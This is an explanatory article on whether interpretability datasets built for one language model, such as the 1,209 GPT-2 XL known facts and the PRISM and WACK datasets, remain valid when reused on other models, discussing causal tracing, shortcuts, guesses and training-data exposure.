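# Whether Interpretability Datasets Built for One Language Model Transfer to Another

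## What is an interpretability dataset, and when is an example valid for a model?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. For language models, this work nearly always starts from a set of prompts. A researcher studying how a model recalls facts, for example, picks prompts on which it does recall facts, runs them through the model, and records or alters the computation between the input and the answer. An interpretability dataset is a set of such prompts, often with labels, chosen to study how a model produces some behaviour internally. Good datasets take work to build, so researchers reuse them, often on models newer than the one they were built for. A reused dataset may not suit the new model, because a prompt that brings out the behaviour in one model may not bring it out in another.

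### Internal states and how researchers study them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, and it differs between model families. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", the expected next token is "Seattle".

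To make that choice, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token position at a time. The vector at a given token and layer is called an internal state, or hidden state. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 480 internal states, and the model computes its prediction from the last token's state in the last layer.

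None of those 480 vectors is marked as the place where the model looked up Seattle. To find that place, a researcher needs a prompt on which the model does the lookup. If the model answers "Portland", there may be no successful recall to find.

Causal tracing shows the dependence most clearly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The clean run records every internal state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops. A final run keeps the noise but puts one internal state back to its clean value, to see how much of the probability returns. The gain is the indirect effect of that state:

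indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of the correct answer in each run. Over 1,000 factual prompts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a single state at layer 15, over the last token of the subject's name, won back 8.7 percentage points on average. When Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the two kinds of module separately, the MLPs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They took this as a sign that MLPs in the middle layers recall stored facts about the subject.

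The method has little to measure on a fact that the model gets wrong. If the clean run gives "Seattle" a probability of 1%, noise can remove at most that 1%, and restoring a state can recover no more than that. Park and Jo (2026) encountered this problem in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They report the effect as a share of the lost probability, dividing the gain by P(clean) − P(corrupted). When they compared models at equal confidence, they excluded every fact with a clean probability below 0.1 because a small denominator makes the ratio unstable.

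Attention knockout blocks connections between token positions to find where information has to travel, whereas causal tracing locates the information. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer "Apple") and blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens, a few layers at a time. In GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, doing this in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

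A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal states. For example, a researcher might record the state at the last token of many company names, label each company with its industry, and train the probe to predict the industry from the state. If the probe succeeds on names that were not in its training data, the state contains information about the industry. This does not show that the model uses the information, which is why *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) turns from probes to causal tracing. Probes also depend on the dataset more than the other two methods do, because they learn to predict the labels they are given, including incorrect ones.

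### The 1,209 known facts

The most reused prompts in this area come from the causal tracing work just described. Meng and colleagues had built CounterFact, a large collection of statements about the world, each with a subject, a relation and a correct object. The full dataset is generic, because its labels record facts that can be written down without testing a model. For tracing, though, Meng and colleagues needed facts that GPT-2 XL in particular could supply. They let the model continue the CounterFact templates, always taking the most probable next token, and looked for continuations that named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They used the text before that object as the prompt.

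The paper describes a random sample of 1,000 such prompts, but later papers that use the set report 1,209. The known-fact filter keeps only the prompts that the model under study completes correctly, which turns a generic dataset into a model-specific one. GPT-2 XL also generated part of the wording, so an odd phrase like "the language spoken is a mixture of" probably came from the model.

Meng and colleagues first reused the prompts in the same paper, running them on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX after dropping the cases in which the larger models would have predicted a different word. Geva and colleagues repeated the selection procedure for each of their models and ended with 1,209 queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Four years after the original paper, Park and Jo ran the 1,209 facts on four newer models, including two masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out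 positions instead of always predicting the next token. They filtered the facts again for each model and note that the retained subset differs across the four.

Other researchers applied the same filter to new prompts. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), a study of how models handle a false statement placed in the prompt, used 10,000 CounterFact examples that have one-token answers and that the model completes correctly. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced 500 facts tied to dates, all of which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly. The filter can leave few examples. When *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) extended the 2024 study to MQuAKE, another collection of factual prompts, GPT-2 small completed only about 500 of the base prompts correctly, and a further check on its answers left 228.

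### What makes an example valid

All of these studies use a correct answer as the sign that the model recalled a fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) object that a model can give the correct answer without recalling the fact. For example, a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised where she was born, or it may put "Sweden" after any name that sounds Swedish. They call a prediction that rests on the memorised association *exact fact recall*, and a confident prediction that rests on a surface cue, such as the sound of a name, *heuristics recall*.

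A model can predict a plausible citizenship from a name alone. Saynova and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on generated names, which they had checked against Wikidata to exclude real people. For "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of", the model's top predictions included "Japan", although it cannot have memorised the citizenship of an invented man. The known-fact filter cannot distinguish such guesses from memorised facts. When Saynova and colleagues audited the 1,209 prompts, they flagged 510 as possible heuristics recall.

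An example is valid for a model if, besides being correct, its prompt fits the model's tokenizer, the model shows the behaviour under study on that prompt, and the model does so by the process under study. These three conditions depend on both the prompt and the model. For instance, the prompt about Lindgren's birth in Sweden may be a good example of recall for GPT-2 XL but not for a similar model, even though the fact is true whichever model is tested.

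The tokenizer matters because most of these methods measure the probability of a single next token. If the tokenizer splits the answer into several tokens, the researcher has to decide what counts as the answer. Geva and colleagues accept the first token, so "Wash" counts as "Washington", whereas Park and Jo keep a fact only if the first token is the full answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, avoids the problem in one task by using only names that are a single token in every model it tests. This choice affects few CounterFact answers. Of the 20,877 target answers that Park and Jo counted, 20,534 are one token long for LLaMA-3 and 20,442 for LLaDA, one of the diffusion models.

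Researchers most often check whether the model shows the behaviour at all. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well for an analysis of its internals to be meaningful. In their results, GPT-2 Small has an accuracy of 0.92 on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary", and 0.00 on addition. Llama-3.1 8B, a far larger model, scores 0.95 on addition but only 0.69 on the sentences about Mary and John, so a dataset that suits a small model does not automatically suit a larger one. The behaviour can also be a wrong answer, since somebody who studies errors needs prompts on which the model errs.

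The process is much harder to establish because the output doesn't reveal it. It is also what the study is meant to discover, so it is awkward to select examples by process in advance. Saynova and colleagues therefore rely on indirect signs. They test whether the prediction survives a rephrasing of the prompt, and count an answer of the right type that does not survive as guesswork. They also test whether the name or the wording would produce the same prediction without the rest of the fact. Finally, they use the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether the model is likely to have memorised anything about it. None of these checks proves which process the model used. Saynova and colleagues concede that their filters show only that a surface cue could have been at work, and that some questionable examples slip through. The checks are still much better than assuming that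 the model recalled every correct answer from memory.

Another reason not to rely on correctness alone is that the same filter may select different kinds of prompts in different models. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which re-examines the experiments in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found signs of more factual recall in Pythia-6.9B than in the smaller GPT-2. It suggests the filter as an explanation, since GPT-2 could answer fewer difficult facts and its share of the dataset may therefore have held more prompts that need no recall. This is a plausible conjecture, and if it is right, the two models' sets measured different things even though they passed the same test.

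### What "transfer" can mean

A claim that a dataset transfers from one model to another may be about the prompts, the labels or text that come with them, or the detector or finding that researchers derived from the dataset. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others.

Researchers can test prompts by running the new model on them and counting how many are still valid. Refiltering the prompts, as Park and Jo did, checks the behaviour and usually the tokenizer, but not the process.

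Labels need more care because some describe the world and others describe a model's behavior. The label "Singapore" for "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" is correct for every model. The label "known" records how one model responded when tested, so applying it to another model is a guess. Text raises a similar problem because researchers often give one model sentences that another model wrote. The 1,209 prompts are a mild case, since a model finished their wording. To find out whether reusing labels or text does harm, researchers can regenerate them with the new model and compare the results.

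A detector, such as a trained probe, consists of weights fitted to the internal states of one model. Testing whether it transfers to another model requires measuring its accuracy on that model's states. Testing whether a finding transfers requires repeating the experiment on the other model. The claim that MLPs at the last token of the subject's name carry factual recall has been tested this way several times, and the results do not all agree. In Park and Jo's study, the selected prompts differed from model to model, but the early-to-middle MLP site appeared in all four models. The location of the effect carried over better than its strength, which was lower in the diffusion models even on facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence.

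Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, got a different result with 100 correctly predicted CounterFact prompts. The MLP pattern held for GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the attention modules in the earliest layers mattered more. However, cutting those modules out of the traced path barely reduced the effect, which Choe and colleagues attribute to the cut not fully suppressing attention. A harsher intervention, setting the modules' outputs to zero, gave results consistent with the original tracing. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is a distilled version of Qwen, so it adds little independent support. Park and Jo also saw an early attention contribution in their larger Qwen model, but the MLP site still contributed more. The two studies differ in model size, prompts and how they scale the effect.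 Until someone varies these one at a time, it is hard to say whether Qwen recalls facts differently or whether the examples made it look that way.

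## Why is the same example valid for one model and not for another?

Two models can complete the same prompt correctly for different reasons. One may have memorised the fact because it appeared thousands of times in the training data. The other may have been trained on few mentions of the fact and still answer correctly, because the subject's name suggests the answer or by a lucky guess. The prompt is then an example of recall only in the first model.

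### Exposure during training

Language models learn facts from their training corpus, the large body of text they are trained to predict. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model's knowledge depends on that text. For each question in two quiz-style collections, they counted the documents in the corpus that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" On one collection, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

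The document counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, while the models did worst on them, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder.

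A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong. The second model had 30% less training text and was slightly worse overall, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell most on the questions that lost the most documents. A question that lost many documents could be a good example of recall for the first model and useless for the second, although the two have the same design.

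Model size also matters. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M.

Counting documents in a corpus takes a lot of computing, and many developers do not publish their corpora. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) therefore measured a subject's popularity by the page views of its Wikipedia article. They tested ten models on 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. Popularity predicted correct answers better for some models than for others, with a correlation of about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B and 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 answered only 19% correctly, against 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters. Mallen and colleagues conclude that larger models can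 reliably memorise facts about less popular subjects than smaller models can, but still not about obscure ones.

Later researchers could directly count how often a fact appears in the training data because some developers now publish all of their models' training data. They usually use OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in OLMo's corpus and the probability that the model recalls it. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.4 for GPT-3, because Mallen and colleagues correlated popularity with individual right and wrong answers.

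Exposure also affects what happens inside the model, which is what an interpretability researcher cares about. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For some relations, a simple formula can stand in for much of the model's computation:

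o ≈ W s + b

Here, s is the internal state at the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject in the relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation. They used the same eight for every model, including examples that a model got wrong, and found that this worked as well as using only correct ones. To test the formula, they used it to edit the subject's state. For example, an edit might aim to make a model that was about to complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" answer "guitar" instead. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

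The score was higher for relations whose subjects and answers often appeared together in training (a correlation of 0.82). The average score was above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. It did not matter whether those appearances came early or late in training. If a relation's pairs had appeared together 1,500 times in each corpus, a researcher could expect a clean linear representation in OLMo-7B but would be less confident of finding one in the other two models. Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to conclude why the thresholds differ, although size may be part of the reason.

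A model can answer correctly even when a relation falls below the thresholds. OLMo-7B names the constellation of a star with 84% accuracy when the prompt includes five worked examples, yet the causality score for that relation is 44%, and its star-constellation pairs appeared together 21 times on average. A known-fact filter would keep most of these prompts, even though the model may not handle them the way it handles prompts about countries and cities.

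Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the link between frequency and linear structure carries over to another model. They fitted a regression on OLMo-7B that uses how well the formula works to predict how often an answer appeared in training, then applied it to GPT-J. There, 65% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, against 31% for a baseline that always predicts the average frequency. The result was weaker from GPT-J to OLMo, at 49% against 41%, with wide margins of error. Single predictions can also be badly wrong. The regression predicted that "Princess Diana" appeared 5,826 times in GPT-J's corpus when working from Prince William, but 131 times when working from Prince Harry. The true count is 27,094. The general relationship therefore seems to transfer, but it is too imprecise to identify which individual facts another model has seen often enough.

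### Shortcuts that models learn

A model that has not memorised a fact can often find the answer from a cue in the prompt. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes two such cues for BERT, an early language model that fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence. One is name bias, where BERT guesses from how a person's name sounds. It correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The other is lexical overlap, where the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat".

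Poerner and colleagues measured how much BERT gained from these cues by removing the prompts that offered them from LAMA, a standard collection of factual prompts. The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2% on the full collection, 22.3% after they removed prompts with overlapping names, and 20.2% after they also removed those with revealing personal names. When they replaced each name with a vector for the person or thing it refers to, the same removals lowered the score by less than one point. This suggests that BERT's larger drop was not simply due to the remaining prompts being harder.

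They found the revealing names by prompting BERT itself with sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three, they dropped the question. The cleaned collection therefore reflects BERT's associations, and another model may have different ones. Even ERNIE and KnowBert, which are versions of BERT with added information about people and things, did not always agree with it. For the French-speaking actor Daniel Ceccaldi, BERT and KnowBert answered "Italian" and ERNIE answered "French". For Orane Demazis, another French-speaking actor, BERT answered "Albanian" and the other two answered "French". These are only a few illustrative names, but they show how one model can answer a prompt with a fact while another guesses from the name.

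Prompt bias comes from the wording around the name. A model trained on text that often contains "was born in London" may answer "London" for anyone. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this bias with a second collection that covers the same 41 relations as LAMA. In LAMA a few answers are very common, whereas in the new collection every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT's predictions hardly shifted to match. Its five most frequent answers per relation made up 52% of its predictions on the new collection, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the questions. Its precision dropped from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on the new collection.

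Cao and colleagues then hid the subject. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was present. They call this behaviour "guided guessing", in which the wording supplies a set of likely answers and the subject only slightly changes the choice. Guided guessing can make a bad prompt score well. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" scored 11%, while "x was born in y", which is about birthplace, scored 40% because its wording happened to suggest cities that were common answers in the collection.

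Shortcuts also appear in models newer and larger than BERT. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that the training data can determine which shortcuts a model uses. They trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Early in training, the models chose the country they had seen more often, in this case France. Later they chose by position, always favouring the country named first or the one named last. They began to choose the larger country only after that.

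Chan and colleagues kept the model design and the total amount of training text fixed and varied the share of sentences that make such comparisons. At 0.01% or less, the models relied on position throughout training. At 0.1% they went through all three stages, and at 1% they went directly from frequency to the correct answer. When Chan and colleagues made the training text mention countries more evenly, the models relied on frequency much less. They found the same stages in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, although not every stage appeared for every task and size.

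A correct answer may not reveal which strategy a model used. China is larger than Luxembourg and also appears far more often in OLMo-2's corpus (441 million mentions versus 6.8 million), so a model that only compares frequencies will correctly answer which country is larger. Filtering out wrong answers would therefore keep this pair in the dataset for that model as well as for one that compares areas.

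### Guesses that happen to be right

Most language models have no built-in way to decline a question, so they answer even when they lack the relevant knowledge. In an example from Saynova and colleagues, GPT-2 XL completes "Joseph Clay was originally from" with "Ohio". Ohio is the right type of answer, a place, but Clay came from Philadelphia. With enough prompts, some of these guesses will be correct.

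Suppose a relation has ten possible answers and a model picks one at random for each of 1,000 facts it does not know. About 100 of its answers will be right, and all 100 will pass the known-fact filter. A second model guessing independently will also get about 100 right, but only about ten of them will be facts the first model got right. Real guesses are less random. Mallen and colleagues note that when a relation has few possible answers, models often fall back on the most common one, such as "red" for colours. Models that fall back on the same answers will be right by luck on many of the same prompts, so their agreement on those prompts is not evidence that either knows the fact.

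### The audit of the 1,209 prompts

Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly for these problems and flagged 510 as possible heuristics recall. Of these, 335 showed signs of prompt bias only, 155 of name bias only and 20 of both. None showed lexical overlap. One flagged prompt is "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Italy". They could test for name bias only on the 205 prompts about people in suitable relations, and 175 of these (about 85%) showed signs of it. The paper gives 92.5%, which does not match its own counts.

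They also looked up the popularity of each subject. About 365 prompts have a subject with a popularity below 1,000, where they consider memorisation unlikely. The table combines the two checks. The row for subjects without a reported score and every unflagged count except the 478 were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| Popularity of the subject | Flagged for a shortcut | Not flagged | Total |
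|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| No score reported | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| All prompts | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

Only 478 prompts, about 40% of the set, have a popular subject and no flag, and so remain likely cases of exact fact recall. Even that number may be too high, because some of the 478 may be lucky guesses. The audit could not test for guessing, which requires several wordings of each question, because CounterFact's known facts come with only one. Saynova and colleagues also found signs that models draw on the names of things other than people, but they had no filter for this.

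A flag shows only that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. The test for prompt bias replaces the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" and checks whether the model's original answer is still among its ten most likely answers. This threshold is lenient. "London" could easily be in the top ten for "He was born in", and the test would then flag the prompt even if the model had learned where the person was born. The table gives some reason to suspect that this happens, since the share of flagged prompts is nearly as high for popular subjects (41%) as for unpopular ones (47%). If the flags mostly marked facts the model had not learned, we would expect a larger difference.

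A separate check suggests that the flags for prompt bias do identify prompts where the answer depends less on the subject. Saynova and colleagues added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. It fell less on prompts with this flag (a correlation of −0.41). For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, the noise made the answer more likely, and 18 of those had the flag. Several prompts give the answer away whoever the subject is, such as those that end in "professionally plays the sport of ice". Eight contain "not", so the supposedly correct answer makes the statement false, as in "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of medicine".

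These faults in the wording would be present whichever model is given the prompts, but the 510 flags would not transfer because they depend on GPT-2 XL's own answers. Somebody who wants to run the 1,209 prompts on another model therefore cannot just delete the flagged ones and assume that the rest are valid.

### What popularity can stand for

Page views are easy to look up and do not require access to the training corpus. Their main weakness here is that they are the same for every model. Saynova and colleagues use a cutoff of 1,000 for both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 13B, which is more than eight times as large. Yet Mallen and colleagues found that larger models memorise facts about less popular subjects, so a single cutoff will probably exclude some facts the larger model knows or admit some the smaller one does not.

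*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives an idea of how much the fit varies.

One study compared the popularity of names with the average probability that each of 22 models assigns to their tokens, a rough measure of how familiar a name is to the model. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, and was higher for larger models and for those trained on broader web text.

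Popularity also predicts a model's exposure much better for some subjects than for others. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in OLMo 3's 7.4 trillion tokens of training data. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.76 with page views across the whole sample. But the sample includes only the rarest and most frequent entities of each type, which makes a high overall correlation easy to reach. The correlation was 0.41 among the most frequent entities and 0.10 among the rarest. Popularity can therefore separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but it is almost no help in predicting which of two obscure subjects a model has seen more often.

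*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) also reports a low rank correlation, 0.35, between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, a small body of text by training standards. Counting a subject's entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, is not a reliable alternative to page views. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between those counts and counts in Dolma, an OLMo corpus.

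Page views are also counted per subject, not per fact, so a well-known person may have many page views even if hardly any text mentions their birthplace. When Kandpal and colleagues looked at questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of the subject alone no longer correlated with accuracy. Page views don't distinguish between the different names for one subject either, whereas *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts each name separately.

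A good argument for using popularity is that training corpora resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions in one of their collections by the number of relevant documents in each of five English corpora. The rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is common in one corpus is usually common in the others. Using one popularity score for all models may therefore do little harm for widely discussed facts. The evidence is weaker for rare facts, because Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions for which they found no relevant document. Models trained on corpora with similar rankings may also still know different facts, because models of different sizes need different amounts of exposure to learn a fact.

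For obscure subjects, a model's own judgements of popularity match training counts somewhat better than page views do. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model which of two entities was more popular, its judgements on the rarest entities correlated at 0.31 with the training counts, against 0.10 for page views. A correlation of 0.31 is still weak, so a researcher who needs to know whether a model has memorised a particular obscure fact has to test the model on it.

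## How is a separate dataset built for each model?

One correct answer does not show that a model has memorised a fact, because shortcuts and lucky guesses also produce correct answers. Two published methods check more than whether an answer is correct. Saynova and colleagues sort a model's predictions by the process that most likely produced them. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sort a model's wrong answers by whether the model could have given the right one. Both methods start from facts or questions that any researcher can reuse, then select and label them for each model's dataset according to that model's responses.

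### How PRISM sorts predictions

Saynova and colleagues call their method PRISM, short for Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior. (*PRISM Edit*, mentioned earlier, is a separate project.) They applied it to GPT-2 XL and to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The facts come from LAMA, and the wordings come from ParaRel, a collection of templates that express the same relation in several ways. They wanted templates with the subject first and the answer last, and they excluded relations in which the subject often contains the answer or a few answers dominate, which left seven relations.

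| Relation | One of its templates | Number of templates |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | X was born in | 5 |
| Place of death | X passed away in | 8 |
| Country of citizenship | X is a citizen of | 7 |
| Field of work | X specializes in | 10 |
| Country of origin | X was created in | 16 |
| Place where a group or company formed | X was founded in | 14 |
| Capital of | X is the capital of | 6 |

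For every prompt, PRISM uses the model's three most likely next tokens instead of only the top one. Saynova and colleagues did this to cover more of the model's predictions and to depend less on whether the top one is right. A "correct" prediction in PRISM can therefore be the model's third most likely token, which the known-fact filter would reject.

The test for fact completion checks that a prediction is the right type of answer, so a word such as "the" or "with" fails. For real subjects in the guesswork group, the prediction has to be the correct answer for at least one subject of the same relation in LAMA. The rule for invented subjects is looser, and any capitalised token counts as a place. For example, the GPT-2 XL dataset includes "Hell" as the place that the invented subject Olre Hellspirit was originally from.

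To test for confidence, Saynova and colleagues count how many paraphrases of a prompt lead the model to include the same answer in its top three predictions. An answer is classed as confident if it appears for five or more paraphrases and as a guess if it appears for exactly one. Answers that appear for two, three or four go into neither group. They chose these thresholds by inspecting samples and expect small changes to matter little. The threshold for confidence is stricter for relations with fewer templates. A birthplace has to appear for all five templates, while a country of origin needs only five of sixteen.

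The shortcut test checks for lexical overlap, name bias and prompt bias. For name bias, the model completes the sentence "X is a common name in the following country:" (or "city:"), and the test flags the prediction if it is among the ten most likely continuations. This cutoff is looser than the top three that Poerner and colleagues used for BERT. The test for prompt bias replaces the subject with words such as "He" or "It", as in the audit of the 1,209 prompts.

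These tests produce four groups of prompts:

- *Generic language modelling* consists of 1,000 openings of Wikipedia sentences, cut after at most ten words, such as "Doyle continued to exhibit miniatures until 1835, but by". Saynova and colleagues dropped sentences whose next word starts with a capital or is a number, because it might be a fact. The group serves as a baseline in which the model has no fact to complete.
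- *Guesswork* consists of prompts about real subjects with a popularity of at most 1,000, together with answers of the right type that appear for only one paraphrase.
- *Heuristics recall* consists of prompts about invented subjects. The answer has to be confident, and the filters have to find exactly one kind of shortcut.
- *Exact fact recall* consists of prompts about real subjects with a popularity of at least 1,000. The answer has to be correct, with no shortcut found, for at least five paraphrases.

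Saynova and colleagues used an online name generator to invent the subjects. For the relations about people, they generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles. For the other relations, they generated towns, bands, companies and magazines. Their check against Wikidata could detect only exact matches, so a real person whom Wikidata does not list could still be included.

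PRISM is designed to collect clean examples rather than classify every prediction. It leaves out most predictions that fail a test, and its groups do not measure how often a model recalls, guesses or takes shortcuts in ordinary use.

### Two prompts, followed through the tests

For example, the GPT-2 XL dataset includes the prompt "Thomas Ong is a citizen of". Ong's popularity is 1,418, which is above the cutoff. The model's three most likely next tokens include "Singapore", which LAMA lists as the correct answer. "Singapore" does not appear in his name or among the ten most likely continuations of "Thomas Ong is a common name in the following country:", "He is a citizen of" or "She is a citizen of", so the prediction passes. All seven citizenship templates lead to the same result, and the minimum is five, so the seven prompts enter the exact-recall group.

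The evidence for recall is good but not conclusive. Ong's popularity is only just above the cutoff. His surname is also common in Singapore, so it might have helped the model, even though the model did not list Singapore when prompted about the name alone.

The prompt "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" is about an invented person, so his popularity is 0 and no answer is correct. GPT-2 XL still has "Ukraine" among its top three predictions for six of the seven templates, which counts as confident. "Ukraine" is also among the model's top ten predictions for countries where the name is common, so the filter flags name bias. The filters find no other cue, so the six prompts enter the heuristics group. If "Ukraine" had also been a top-ten prediction for "He", PRISM would have discarded the prediction for having two possible causes.

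The model's answers about a man who does not exist are almost as consistent as its answers about Thomas Ong. A researcher who checked only for consistency would have put both men in the same group.

### What the PRISM datasets contain

The table gives the number of prompts in each group, with the number of distinct facts in brackets. A "fact" about an invented subject is just a combination of subject, relation and predicted answer.

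| Model | Exact fact recall | Heuristics recall | Guesswork | Generic language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,322 (191) | 8,352 (1,868) | 3,282 (3,181) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,481 (580) | 8,414 (1,960) | 2,917 (2,846) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,995 (601) | 9,224 (2,062) | 2,822 (2,220) | 1,000 |

The exact-recall group contains far fewer facts than prompts because each fact contributes at least five paraphrases. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 prompts average about seven per fact. An experiment on 1,000 of them covers at most 191 facts, so its results are less independent than results from 1,000 separate facts would be.

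Llama 2 7B has three times as many facts in this group as GPT-2 XL, but it may not know three times as many, because the rule for a correct answer also differs. Llama's tokenizer tends to split names into smaller pieces, so Saynova and colleagues accept a Llama prediction if it has more than three characters and matches the beginning of the right answer. For example, "Constantin" counts as Constantinople. This is reasonable, since requiring the full name would exclude many facts that the model knows. The published examples do not quite follow the rule, since they include the three-character "Bed" for Bedford, where the band Don Broco started. Short beginnings are also weaker evidence, because they can fit several places.

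The invented names provide a check on the shortcut filters. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects for which the filters found no cue. The model cannot have memorized facts about these subjects, so the filters must have missed something. They caught 8,352 other predictions, which suggests that they missed about one in six. The figure is rough because it leaves out predictions with more than one flag. Just over half of the missed cases, 938, concern capital cities, and PRISM has no filter for what a town's name suggests. In others, the model seems to have confused an invented person with a real one. For example, it gave philosophy as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer", probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

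Saynova and colleagues excluded these 1,771 predictions, but the same gaps affect the exact-recall group, where a prompt is wrongly included if a cue is missed. The popularity cutoff offers some protection, but the model could still rely on the name.

They also report that their results differ between high-probability and low-probability predictions from the same group. Either their confidence test is too crude, or models work differently when an answer has a low probability. Still, causal tracing gives a different pattern for each of the four groups, so the tests seem to separate predictions that the model computes in different ways.

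### Finding errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer

PRISM has no group for errors a model makes despite knowing the correct fact. Simhi and colleagues designed their method, WACK (Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge), to find such errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same basic procedure, adds more natural prompts and tests the labels by altering the models' internal states. Both papers study Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

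Simhi and colleagues drew 30,000 questions at random from each of two datasets, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (a broad range of factual questions), and removed those with answers longer than five tokens. They counted the tokens with Mistral's tokenizer for all three models. Because the models could generate only five tokens, an answer that fits within five Mistral tokens might need more in another model and be cut off, and that model would then appear not to know it. This probably affects few questions, but it shows how a choice made for one model can change another model's labels.

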